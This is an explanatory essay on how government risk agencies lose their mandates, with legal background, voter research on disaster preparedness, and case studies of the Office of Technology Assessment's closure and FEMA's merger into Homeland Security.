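# Risk-focused government agencies after political change, and what their fate suggests for AI bodies

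## How a government agency can lose its mandate

A risk-focused body is a government unit whose main task is to foresee, prevent, prepare for or learn from rare and severe harms, such as pandemics, major floods, chemical explosions or harm from a new technology. Some consist of a dozen people attached to a president or parliament, while others, such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), employ thousands. The newest include the institutes that the American and British governments set up in 2023 to test advanced AI systems, both of which have since been renamed. Such a body usually starts under a government that takes the risk seriously, often just after something has gone wrong, but later governments may not. What usually happens to it then, and does its design make a difference?

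A body's mandate is the task that a law, an order or a minister has given it, and the means to carry it out. It can lose that mandate in four ways. *Abolition* means that the body ceases to exist in law or stops operating because its funding has ended. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science and technology, lost its funding and closed in 1995. *Absorption* means that the body moves into a larger organisation with a different main purpose, as FEMA did when it joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. *Hollowing out* means that the founding law stays in place but most of the staff, leadership or output disappears. Congress created a White House pandemic office by statute in 2022, and in 2025 that office lost nearly all its staff. *Reorientation* means that the body keeps working under a changed mission or changed priorities. Britain's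 AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers tied its work more closely to crime and national security.

These outcomes overlap, and a single label can hide most of what happened. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that founded OTA, so a count based on statutes would include OTA even though it no longer operates. Conversely, a department can close an office but continue its programme elsewhere in the department. Each case therefore requires checking separately whether the founding law or order is still in force, whether the body has money, whether it has staff, including someone in charge, and whether anyone still does the work it was founded to do.

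### Who can close what

In the United States, how easily a government body can be abolished depends a good deal on who created it. Congress creates a statutory body by passing an act, and only another act can repeal it. An executive-created body comes from a president, a department head or some other official, and the same office can end it without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a legal overview by the research arm of Congress, traces many offices inside departments to a general "housekeeping" statute that lets department heads arrange their own business. Department heads can have wide latitude even over well-known units, as when the Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one agency to another in 2003 and back in 2005. According to *The President's Reorganization Authority*, published by the Heritage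 Foundation, a conservative think tank, a president may abolish an office that he established but may not reorganise the executive branch in direct violation of an act of Congress.

President Nixon tested that limit in 1973. He wanted to abolish the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had created by statute, and his January budget message requested no money for it for the coming fiscal year. The agency's head then told grant recipients to start winding down. But Congress had ordered the programmes to run until June 1975 and had already funded them to the end of June 1973. A federal district court in Washington stopped the early shutdown and held that the plan to terminate the agency exceeded its head's authority. The ruling was clear, but the Congressional Research Service describes the case law on this point as limited and notes that Congress and the executive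 often settle reorganisation disputes by compromise. The court also could not have funded the agency for the following year.

Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically allowed the president to submit plans for reorganising agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). Under most versions of this authority, a plan took effect unless one or both houses voted it down. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, including the 1978 plan that created FEMA. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional, Congress passed a law ratifying the plans already in force, and the authority lapsed in 1984. Members introduced bills in both houses to revive it in February 2025. Unless it is revived, a president who wants to merge or abolish agencies created by statute needs the power to do so from an existing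 law or a new one.

In the United States, the law that permits a body to exist and act (authorization) is separate from the law that lets it spend money (appropriation). Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that this separation comes from House and Senate rules rather than the Constitution. Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorization has expired, and does so often enough that the Congressional Budget Office publishes a list every year. Congress can also give a fully authorized body no money. The body's legal duties then remain in force, as Saturno points out, even though it cannot afford to perform them. Its managers may not cover the shortfall with funds that Congress voted for something else.

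A small agency can lose its funding even when nobody has the votes to repeal the law that created it. Repeal requires both houses to pass a bill and, normally, the president to sign it. Annual funding requires the same agreement every year, so a firm refusal by one chamber can be enough to cut it off.

Many senior agency posts require Senate confirmation, and an acting official may hold such a post while it is empty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains the rules. The post's first assistant takes over by default, but the president may instead choose certain senior officials of the agency or anyone the Senate has already confirmed to another post. If the president has nominated nobody, the acting official can usually serve for 210 days, or 300 days for certain vacancies around the start of a president's first term, according to the Center for Presidential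 Transition (2024), which advises incoming administrations. After that, the post is legally vacant, and only the agency's head can perform the duties that the law reserves for that post; if the vacant post is the head's own, no one can perform them.

In practice, agencies can sometimes get around these limits. Most duties can be delegated, and Brannon and Wilhelm (2025), in *The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998*, note that courts have sometimes let officials carry on a vacant office's work in this way, possibly without being bound by the time limits. In 2025, however, a federal appeals court rejected one such arrangement on the grounds that it amounted to acting service. The Vacancies Act also covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, so if a department head appoints the director of a small unit, the Act does not prevent that post from staying empty for years. Even a lawful acting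 head starts at a disadvantage. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* argues that acting officials often lack the perceived authority that comes with confirmation, and many are doing another job at the same time.

Congress could once also protect agency leaders by letting the president dismiss them only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Much of that protection ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the one exception that the majority kept, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A board that only investigates and makes recommendations might claim this exception, but it is unclear whether it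 would succeed.

Parliamentary systems divide these powers differently. A British prime minister can usually merge, split or rename departments without a new act, and many specialist units have no legal existence apart from their department, so a minister can close one by announcement. Abolishing a body established by an act of Parliament requires Parliament's consent, but a government with a working majority can normally get it. A statute therefore protects an agency less in Britain than in the United States, except when the upper house or a coalition partner resists, or when no party has a majority. The most senior official in a British department is a career civil servant who stays on when the government changes, which helps keep the department steady.

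### Why prevention wins few friends

All this law would matter less if risk-focused bodies had powerful supporters, but most do not. When they succeed, nobody can point to the flood or epidemic they prevented, while their costs appear in the budget every year. The people they protect are also hard to organise, because they do not know that they are the ones who will need the protection. Farmers who have lost a crop can lobby for compensation, but the people whom a stronger levee will save in twenty years cannot lobby for it to be built.

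Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested part of this argument on American elections. For nearly all of the 3,141 US counties, they matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. They divided the spending into relief, which the government paid out after a disaster, and preparedness, which included measures such as flood control, hazard mitigation and contingency planning. They estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending there rose in the three years before the vote. The model controls for fixed differences between counties and for nationwide shifts in each election, so the estimates come from changes within counties over time.

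Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. In the same model, the coefficient for preparedness was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.454 for relief. The preparedness estimate is precise enough to distinguish it from relief, since even the top of its 95% confidence interval (about 0.07) is far below the relief figure.

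Healy and Malhotra found that disaster preparedness prevented far more damage than it cost. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with a fall of about 0.105% in disaster damage during the next. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and the preceding preparedness spending only $670 million, so each dollar averted about $7.37 of damage within a single presidential term. When they included later terms, assuming a 4% interest rate and 6% annual depreciation, the value of each dollar rose to about $15. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

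The exact figures are uncertain. The $15 is an average over past projects, and the two researchers acknowledge that the next project on the list may well be worth less. The standard error on the damage estimate alone allows anything from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in the first term, but that whole range is above a dollar.

The reasons for the voters' indifference are less clear. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain it, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, where credit was easy to assign, and they ignored large projects as much as small ones. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, won none. This fits the idea that people reward benefits they receive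 personally. But only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention spending paid directly to them. The study also had no measure of media coverage, so it could not test whether coverage played a part.

The study is also about spending, so applying it to agencies is an inference. Voters can at least see a levee, while an office that writes reports about hazards that have not yet occurred has even less to show them. It would be surprising if such an office did better with voters, but the county data cannot show whether it does.

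Disasters can quickly build support for spending on prevention. California's engineers had warned for some time about the levees of the Central Valley. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, where little of the money would go. Large investments in airline security similarly followed the September 11 attacks. Voters also judge how officials respond to disasters. Gasper and Reeves (2011), who studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006, found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to how those incumbents act. After Katrina, for example, the president's party suffered heavy losses in 2006 and 2008 despite $94.8 billion in federal relief payments.

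Public demand for protection fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Healy and Malhotra describe an earlier case in the same city, where Hurricane Betsy prompted a federal levee project in 1965. Its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, three years after Hurricane Katrina. A body created after a disaster may therefore have only a few years to secure a firm legal footing, a budget line and some allies.

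### Which cases, and why the famous ones mislead

In each of the following cases, from the United States, Australia, Israel and Hungary, a risk-focused body faced a government with other priorities, and the remaining documents show what happened to its legal basis, funding, staff and function. Some of the bodies survived. Two American accident-investigation boards are useful to compare because they do similar work but have different legal foundations.

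These are still the best-documented cases, but they are a poor sample. Closures produce news coverage, memoirs, hearings and campaigns for revival, while an agency whose budget is routinely renewed leaves little record. Anyone who studies only the famous closures will find traits the closed agencies shared and will be tempted to call them causes. Suppose eight of ten well-known closed agencies had fewer than 200 staff. We could not infer that small agencies are at greater risk without knowing how many equally small agencies were still open.

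There is also a bias in the other direction. The record probably understates how often the weakest bodies disappear, because a six-person unit created by the executive can vanish in a staff reshuffle without a press release. Individual cases can show how a mandate was lost, who had the power to take it away and which obstacles held, but measuring how often this happens requires statistical studies that follow whole populations of agencies from their creation.

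## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

For a little over twenty years, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the likely benefits and harms of new technologies and set out options for legislators. Its closure in 1995 is probably the best-known case of a risk-focused body losing its funding. Politicians' reluctance to hear from scientists, which OTA's defenders tend to blame, explains only part of the closure, because a majority of the House of Representatives had voted three months earlier to keep OTA's work going.

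### An agency for committees

Congress wanted its own experts because the president had so many. In the early 1960s, members were voting on space, weapons and research programmes that the executive branch had designed, and the scientists who testified about a programme had often conceived it. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces members' complaint about this reliance through a decade of hearings. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, linked the complaint to a newer worry about pollution and other side effects of technology. From 1966 he promoted "technology assessment", which meant trying to work out a technology's good and bad effects in advance.

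Some critics suspected that the proposal was a plan for regulation and called it "technology arrestment". Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee in 1970 that nobody could trace all the effects of a technology even in hindsight, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Some members of Congress feared that a new office would take over their powers. Daddario and his allies answered by promising that the office would only supply information. Kunkle argues that Congress controlled OTA so tightly that it mostly answered requests from committees and never became an independent early-warning system.

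The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave OTA the basic function of providing "early indications" of the probable effects of technology. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, describes how the agency was governed. A board of six senators and six representatives, with each group split evenly between the parties, set the agency's policy. Its chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The board appointed the director, who was a non-voting member, for a term of up to six years and could remove the director early. A separate advisory council had ten members from outside government, plus the heads of two older agencies that also worked for Congress: the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service.

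Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. A chair could act for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of the committee, but an ordinary member had no right to request a study. OTA's reports could not recommend a single policy and instead described several options and the likely consequences of each.

A typical study took 18 months to two years, ran to hundreds of pages, and drew on advice from outside experts and interested groups. Houghton, the New York Republican who led the fight to save OTA, counted nearly 750 publications in his tribute *In Memoriam* (1995), including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees in a normal year. Some of its work stayed relevant for years. For example, OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety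 and oil spills after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

OTA's budget for fiscal 1995 was $21.97 million, cut during the year to about $21.3 million. Accounts of the closure put its staff at anywhere from about 140 to more than 200, and most of the difference seems to come from who is counted as staff. The law capped OTA at 143 staff employees from fiscal 1985 to 1995, and until 1991 the agency reported exactly that number. The reported figure jumped to 193 in fiscal 1992 and 210 in 1993. The Congressional Research Service suggests that OTA had begun to include contractors, whom it had always used heavily. If so, it had about 140 employees and a total workforce of around 200.

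### Critics and the missile-defence dispute

Complaints about OTA began well before the Republican victory of 1994, and some came from Democrats. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on Congress's own budget, told the agency that colleagues kept questioning whether it was needed. They called its studies mediocre and unread, and thought other agencies did the same work. A year later the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of writing to suit Senator Edward Kennedy.

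The most damaging quarrel was over missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper for OTA on the space-based weapons the plan might use. According to Rush Holt, a physicist who later sat in the House, OTA's view was that the technology would not work as its backers claimed. A 1984 Heritage Foundation paper accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis, and accused OTA of disclosing highly sensitive information.

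Specialists from the missile-defence programme and from Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, disputed the technical accuracy of Carter's paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three other analysts to review it. They praised the paper and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, so each side could dismiss the other's experts. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

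The same Heritage paper praised OTA's independence and judged its quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. Congress did not punish OTA at the time. The agency's budget kept growing and, adjusted for inflation, peaked in fiscal 1992, eight years after the dispute began.

### The closure, step by step

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress, including the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised smaller government, and their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies. By March 1995 Connie Mack of Florida, the new chairman of the Senate subcommittee that handled this budget, had said he intended to end OTA's funding. *On the Edge* (1995), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics's science-policy news service, repeated *Congressional Quarterly*'s judgment that OTA was "an easy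 kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it. The House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board that year, which left the six senators to run it alone.

The House bill for fiscal 1996 reached the floor in June with no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to restore it. Houghton proposed a cheaper version that would cut the budget to $15 million and move the work into the Congressional Research Service. On 21 June the House adopted Houghton's version 228 to 201, but then rejected the amended proposal 213 to 214. According to FYI's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), Democrats charged that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democratic members who were trying to vote. Both men voted for the amendment the next day, so their votes would have carried it 215 to 214.

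After an uproar, House leaders agreed to cancel the disputed vote and hold it again. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the amendment, and he urged them to support the Speaker. They passed it anyway on 22 June, by 220 to 204, as the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) confirms. (The Congressional Research Service's history is mistaken in reporting that the amendment failed.)

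Unlike the House, the Senate voted against keeping OTA's work going. Its Appropriations Committee left OTA out of its bill and objected to the House's solution, arguing that a merger would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service. On 20 July Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, offered a bipartisan amendment to keep OTA's functions for $15 million while the Librarian of Congress planned a larger merger of OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office. The Senate rejected it by 54 to 45, as FYI's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported the next day.

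The bills then went to a conference committee, where members of both houses settle the differences between them. Packard had already promised to fight there for OTA's closure, and nearly all of the likely Republican conferees had voted against the agency. Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that the conferees dropped OTA on 27 July. Both chambers then had to accept or reject the whole bill, and few members would reject Congress's entire budget to save one small agency.

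OTA's staff spent the summer finishing what they could. The agency expected to publish 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so, some of them as photocopies because there was no time to print them. It closed on 29 September 1995. Four days later President Clinton vetoed the bill because he thought Congress should not fund itself before it had finished the rest of the budget. An identical bill became law on 19 November, seven weeks after OTA closed.

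### Why OTA, and not its neighbours

Saving money was one of the official reasons, but the savings were small. OTA's $22 million was less than 1% of the legislative budget, and Houghton's compromise would have saved $7 million of that anyway. Fazio also pointed out that the House bill was $26 million below its spending ceiling, enough to fund the whole agency. Closing OTA mattered more as a symbol, because a majority about to cut other people's programmes could show that it had first abolished something of its own. This motive explains why Republican leaders wanted to close some part of Congress's own organisation, but not why they chose OTA over the other parts available.

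Perceived bias helps explain why OTA was singled out for closure, at least by the people at the top. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article that argues for reviving the agency, quotes two journalists who wrote that Gingrich "particularly despised" it because it had cast doubt on conservative ideas. The dispute over missile defence is the obvious example. The evidence on how much this mattered is mixed, even within one person's accounts. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote just after its closure that it was small and got lost in the rush to downsize. Thirty years later he put part of the blame on its highly visible missile-defence work.

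Several prominent Republicans clearly did not think OTA was a liberal front. Henry Hyde spoke in favor of Houghton's plan in the House. Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens co-sponsored the Senate amendment, and Charles Grassley, who had sat on OTA's board since 1987, vouched for its work. Even Packard conceded on the floor that it had "done a good job". Politicians have reason to be polite about a popular agency they are closing, so his praise is weak evidence, but he did not need to allege bias to make his case.

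Slowness was a fair criticism of OTA. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that some reports arrived after Congress had already legislated, and OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened. OTA did brief committees and testify while studies were under way. But slowness was a weak reason to close OTA, because the alternative its critics proposed was no faster. The House committee suggested that Congress could turn to the National Academy of Sciences, whose studies also took about 18 months on average, and arranging the contract for one could add another six to nine months.

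Packard mainly argued that OTA was redundant because GAO, the Congressional Research Service and outside bodies could do the same studies. Grassley replied that only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, while 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates in those fields, and that GAO itself relied on OTA for technical material. Later events mostly support Grassley. GAO published no technology assessment until 2002, and the Congressional Research Service never received the task. Congress did request more reports from the National Academies, with 59 in 1997 and 1998 compared with the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress, but the number returned to normal within four years.

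That fall may have occurred because the Academies' reports were too slow or too remote from legislating to replace OTA's. Another possible explanation is that Congress never wanted this kind of advice as much as OTA's admirers supposed. If so, most members could manage without the work, as Packard said, although he was wrong that others were doing it.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber treated OTA's neutrality as a strategy for survival. An agency with a single client can share that client's politics, but OTA worked for many committees whose leaders disagreed with one another, and it would have lost some of them by taking sides. Neutrality served OTA well while those leaders stayed in place. It earned the agency respect from many people but gave very few of them a personal reason to fight for it.

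*Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) similarly reported OTA supporters' view that the agency had so little direct contact with most members that the chairmen and newcomers who took over in 1995 hardly knew what it did. Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." This explanation flatters OTA's supporters because it attributes the closure to a virtue, but it fits the pattern of support. Only 31 members of Congress ever served on OTA's board, and two of the agency's most active Republican defenders, Houghton and Grassley, were among them.

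This account also best explains why GAO and the Congressional Research Service survived. Any member, however junior, could ask the Congressional Research Service a question and get an answer within days or even hours, so closing it would have hurt every office in Congress. GAO's audits gave members of both parties material for overseeing the executive branch. Both agencies were large enough to keep working after a cut, and the duplication argument depended on their staying open, since they were supposed to take over OTA's work. The Senate committee even opposed making the Congressional Research Service absorb OTA.

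The budget drive created pressure to eliminate an agency, and OTA was the one the fewest members would miss. Even so, the closure was not inevitable, and OTA came within five Senate votes of being spared. The leadership's dislike probably mattered most after the House vote, when the conferees rejected the $15 million compromise. The public debates do not show how much that choice came from Gingrich's personal hostility and how much from a wish to point to at least one complete closure.

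### A law without an agency

The 1972 act is still in force, so on paper OTA still has a board, a director's post and the right to demand information from federal departments, but nobody has served on the board or as director since 1995. The law that ended its funding referred to the office's "abolition" and provided for the disposal of its records, library, computers and photocopiers, so very little survives beyond the legal design.

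A surviving statute makes revival simpler. In 1995, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises on federal agencies' procedures. It revived the conference in 2009 with an appropriation of just $1.5 million. Congress could in principle revive OTA the same way, without passing a new founding law. The board would then have to be filled, find a director, and wait for the director to recruit an entire staff.

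Supporters of OTA have tried repeatedly to reopen it. Representative Rush Holt introduced bills to re-establish it in 2001 and 2003, with 87 and 65 co-sponsors, but neither got beyond a subcommittee. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against an amendment to give OTA $2.5 million. Supporters came closest in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million to restart the office, but the final law for fiscal 2020 left the money out. They could not reopen OTA without the Senate's support, although its opponents had closed it in 1995 without a House majority for ending its work.

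The same year, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to correct the weakness in OTA's original design. It would have let any member of Congress request a study and required the office to offer quick briefings and informal advice as well as long reports. A companion bill in the Senate had a Republican sponsor, Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Duffany found that support for the House bill has since shrunk, from 51 co-sponsors in 2019, one of them a Republican, to 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million in the fiscal 2026 budget. Tillis's staff said he did not plan to sponsor the Senate bill again.

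One reason for the lack of urgency is that GAO has gradually taken over part of OTA's job. In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and its study of biometric technology for border control appeared in November 2002. The Congressional Research Service lists only 16 GAO technology assessments up to April 2020, with none between 2005 and 2010 or between 2011 and 2015. OTA's output was clearly much larger, although its total of 750 publications is not directly comparable because it includes shorter papers.

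In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, set up a larger science office called the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. By September 2025 it had published close to 40 more assessments, along with two-page explainers and a first report on emerging trends. When the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed Congress's science advice in 2019, it did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had spent so long building up GAO instead. Critics say that GAO still has the habits of an auditing agency and offers fewer policy options than OTA did.

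GAO's technology assessment work is no better protected than OTA's was. As of 2020, Congress had never given GAO statutory authority for it and had relied on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half. Gene Dodaro, GAO's head, warned in June that he would have to reduce its staff by 63% and curtail its investment in science and technology. That autumn GAO said it would keep the science team, but its budget for the year was still not final.

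## FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

Unlike OTA, FEMA, the federal disaster agency, has operated without a break since 1979. It pays for relief after large disasters, so members of Congress from every state have a reason to keep it open. But its purpose and its place in government have changed several times. It failed badly in 1992, as an independent agency, and a new administration began to redirect it almost two years before the Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 and absorbed it. Many accounts nevertheless blame the move into the department for FEMA's public failure after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

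### Relief and civil defence

*Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (Hogue and Bea, 2006) traces FEMA's work to two laws from the start of the Cold War. Congress had mostly passed a separate relief law for each disaster until 1950, when it gave the president a standing power to send federal help when a disaster overwhelmed a state. A few months later, Congress set up a civil-defence agency to limit the damage from an enemy attack, and from 1953 this agency also ran disaster relief. The two jobs need some of the same skills, such as evacuating a city and sheltering its people, but they compete for money and attention.

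By the late 1970s several departments shared emergency work, and state governors complained that they had to deal with too many federal offices. President Carter's 1978 reorganisation plan brought most of those offices together in FEMA, which opened in April 1979 with disaster relief from the housing department, civil defence from the Defense Department, and the federal flood-insurance and fire programmes. Its director answered to the president. The plan did not rank FEMA's jobs, so each administration could set its own priorities.

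President Reagan's first FEMA director, Louis Giuffrida, gave much of his attention to nuclear war. In 1982 the administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil-defence programme that included plans to evacuate cities before an attack, but Congress funded only a small part of it. Giuffrida resigned in 1985 amid investigations into the agency's spending. FEMA continued to run a large and partly secret programme to keep the government working after a nuclear strike, while presidents used many of its senior posts to reward political supporters.

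Two hurricanes showed how little this had done for ordinary disasters. After Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina in 1989, Senator Ernest Hollings called FEMA's staff "bureaucratic jackasses". On 24 August 1992, Hurricane Andrew wrecked the southern part of Dade County, Florida. FEMA largely waited for the state to ask for specific kinds of help, although local officials did not yet know how much damage there was. Three days after the storm, Kate Hale, the county's emergency manager, publicly asked where the federal help was. President George H. W. Bush sent his transportation secretary to take charge and ordered in thousands of troops.

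Some members of Congress wanted to abolish FEMA. *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), a National Academy of Public Administration study that Congress had requested, compared the agency to a patient in triage whom the president and Congress must either treat or let die. FEMA was independent throughout this period and its director reported straight to the White House, but it was still not competent at handling hurricanes.

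### Witt, Project Impact and the change of course in 2001

President Clinton chose to reform FEMA. In 1993 he appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency management in Arkansas and was the first FEMA director with such experience. Witt organised the agency around preparedness, response, recovery and mitigation (reducing the damage from future disasters). FEMA moved supplies and staff before states had completed their requests, and after the Midwestern floods of 1993 it helped to buy out thousands of homes on land likely to flood again. In 1996 Clinton gave Witt a place in the cabinet.

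FEMA's legal status barely changed during this recovery. The end of the Cold War helped by weakening the case for civil defence, and Congress repealed the old civil-defence act in 1994. The rest of the improvement seems to have come from a director who knew the work and a president who listened to him, both of whom could be replaced after an election.

In 1997 Witt started Project Impact, a programme to reduce damage from future disasters. FEMA gave each community a modest grant, up to $1 million for the first seven, and required it to recruit local businesses and other partners and choose its own projects. Some communities strengthened houses and schools against earthquakes, while others worked on flooding or wind damage. Nearly 250 communities had joined by early 2001, and the programme cost the federal government about $25 million a year.

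The new Bush administration proposed ending Project Impact in its first budget outline, published on 28 February 2001, saying the programme had not proved effective. That same day, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck near Seattle, one of the seven pilot communities, and officials there credited the programme with preventing some damage. One city's experience could not show whether the programme worked elsewhere. Project Impact depended on FEMA's initiative and yearly funding, and no law required it, so the administration could end it without having a law repealed. Congress continued to fund some mitigation through a separate grant programme.

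The research on American voters found that mitigation wins few votes, and the new FEMA director had doubts about relief spending too. Joe Allbaugh, who had managed Bush's election campaign, told senators in May 2001 that disaster assistance might have become an oversized entitlement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007), the administration reorganised FEMA that spring, reportedly to refocus it on civil defence and counterterrorism. This policy predated the attacks of 11 September, which gave it far more force.

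### What the merger changed

Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002, and FEMA joined the new department on 1 March 2003. FEMA had about 2,500 permanent employees. The department had roughly 180,000, most of whom worked on borders, transport security, immigration and customs. FEMA became the main part of a directorate for emergency preparedness and response. FEMA's head became an under secretary who answered to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whereas Witt had answered to the president.

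The Act moved FEMA's terrorism preparedness work to the directorate for border and transportation security, which also took over a Justice Department office that gave grants to police and fire services. FEMA would still have to work with state and local officials in a disaster, but other parts of the department now controlled much of the money that encouraged those officials to cooperate beforehand. The Government Accountability Office found in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of the money the department gave to first responders that year came from programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism. It also found that most of the skills those responders needed were useful in any kind of disaster, so some of this money still helped to prepare for hurricanes.

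In September 2003 Michael Brown, who had succeeded Allbaugh, sent the secretary a memo warning that moving preparedness elsewhere would cut FEMA off from its core functions and damage its relations with the states. He later complained that the department had taken tens of millions of dollars from FEMA's operating budget. Senate investigators found that between 15% and 20% of the agency's posts had been empty in the years before Katrina. An independent agency can also lose money and staff, but it can argue its case directly to the White House budget office, whereas FEMA first had to persuade department leaders who were preoccupied with the threat of another terrorist attack.

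Joining the department also exposed FEMA to further changes. The Homeland Security Act let the secretary rearrange most parts of the department without a new law. In July 2005 Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that he would use this power to move FEMA's remaining preparedness functions to a new Preparedness Directorate. Congress signalled its approval, and FEMA kept only response, recovery and mitigation.

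Chertoff's reorganisation took effect on 1 October 2005, about a month after Katrina, so it cannot explain why preparations for the storm failed, although waiting for it may have distracted or discouraged staff. If the merger contributed to that failure, it did so through the changes of 2003 and 2004.

### How much of the Katrina failure came from the merger

Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. Floodwalls and levees failed, water covered about 80% of New Orleans, and well over a thousand people died along the Gulf Coast. Survivors waited for days at the city's stadium and convention centre without enough food, water or medical care. A House committee, a Senate committee and the White House published the findings of their inquiries in the first half of 2006.

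The Senate committee's *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* put some of the blame on the merger. It concluded that FEMA's once-strong relations with state and local officials had weakened, partly because other offices had taken over preparedness grants. But the committee also found that FEMA had never built the capacity to handle a catastrophe of Katrina's size, even as an independent agency. Witt's FEMA had coped well with large floods and earthquakes but had never had to rescue and supply the population of a flooded city.

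Leadership received more of the blame. In *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee criticised Chertoff for activating parts of the federal response late or not at all. Brown had worked for a horse-breeding association before he joined FEMA as its lawyer in 2001, and had never run a state or local emergency agency. It is hard to blame the merger for his appointment, because he had become FEMA's deputy director before it took place.

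Brown blamed the department. Hogue and Bea record that he agreed in testimony to Congress that the emphasis on terrorism had weakened the response to natural disasters, while Chertoff maintained that the department still prepared for all hazards. Brown had an obvious interest in this explanation, although his 2003 memo predates the disaster. His conduct during the storm partly undercuts his complaint about access. He telephoned senior White House staff directly and later told senators that dealing with Chertoff would have wasted his time. This left Chertoff, who had the legal authority to direct the federal response, poorly informed.

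State and local governments also made serious mistakes. Mayor Ray Nagin did not order everyone to leave New Orleans until the morning before landfall, and the city had no working plan to move the tens of thousands of people who lacked cars. The Army Corps of Engineers later accepted responsibility for faults in the flood defences it had built, and changing whom FEMA reported to would not have prevented those defences from failing. FEMA and Louisiana had foreseen a disaster on this scale. They rehearsed a very similar storm in 2004, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, but had not finished the follow-up plans before Katrina.

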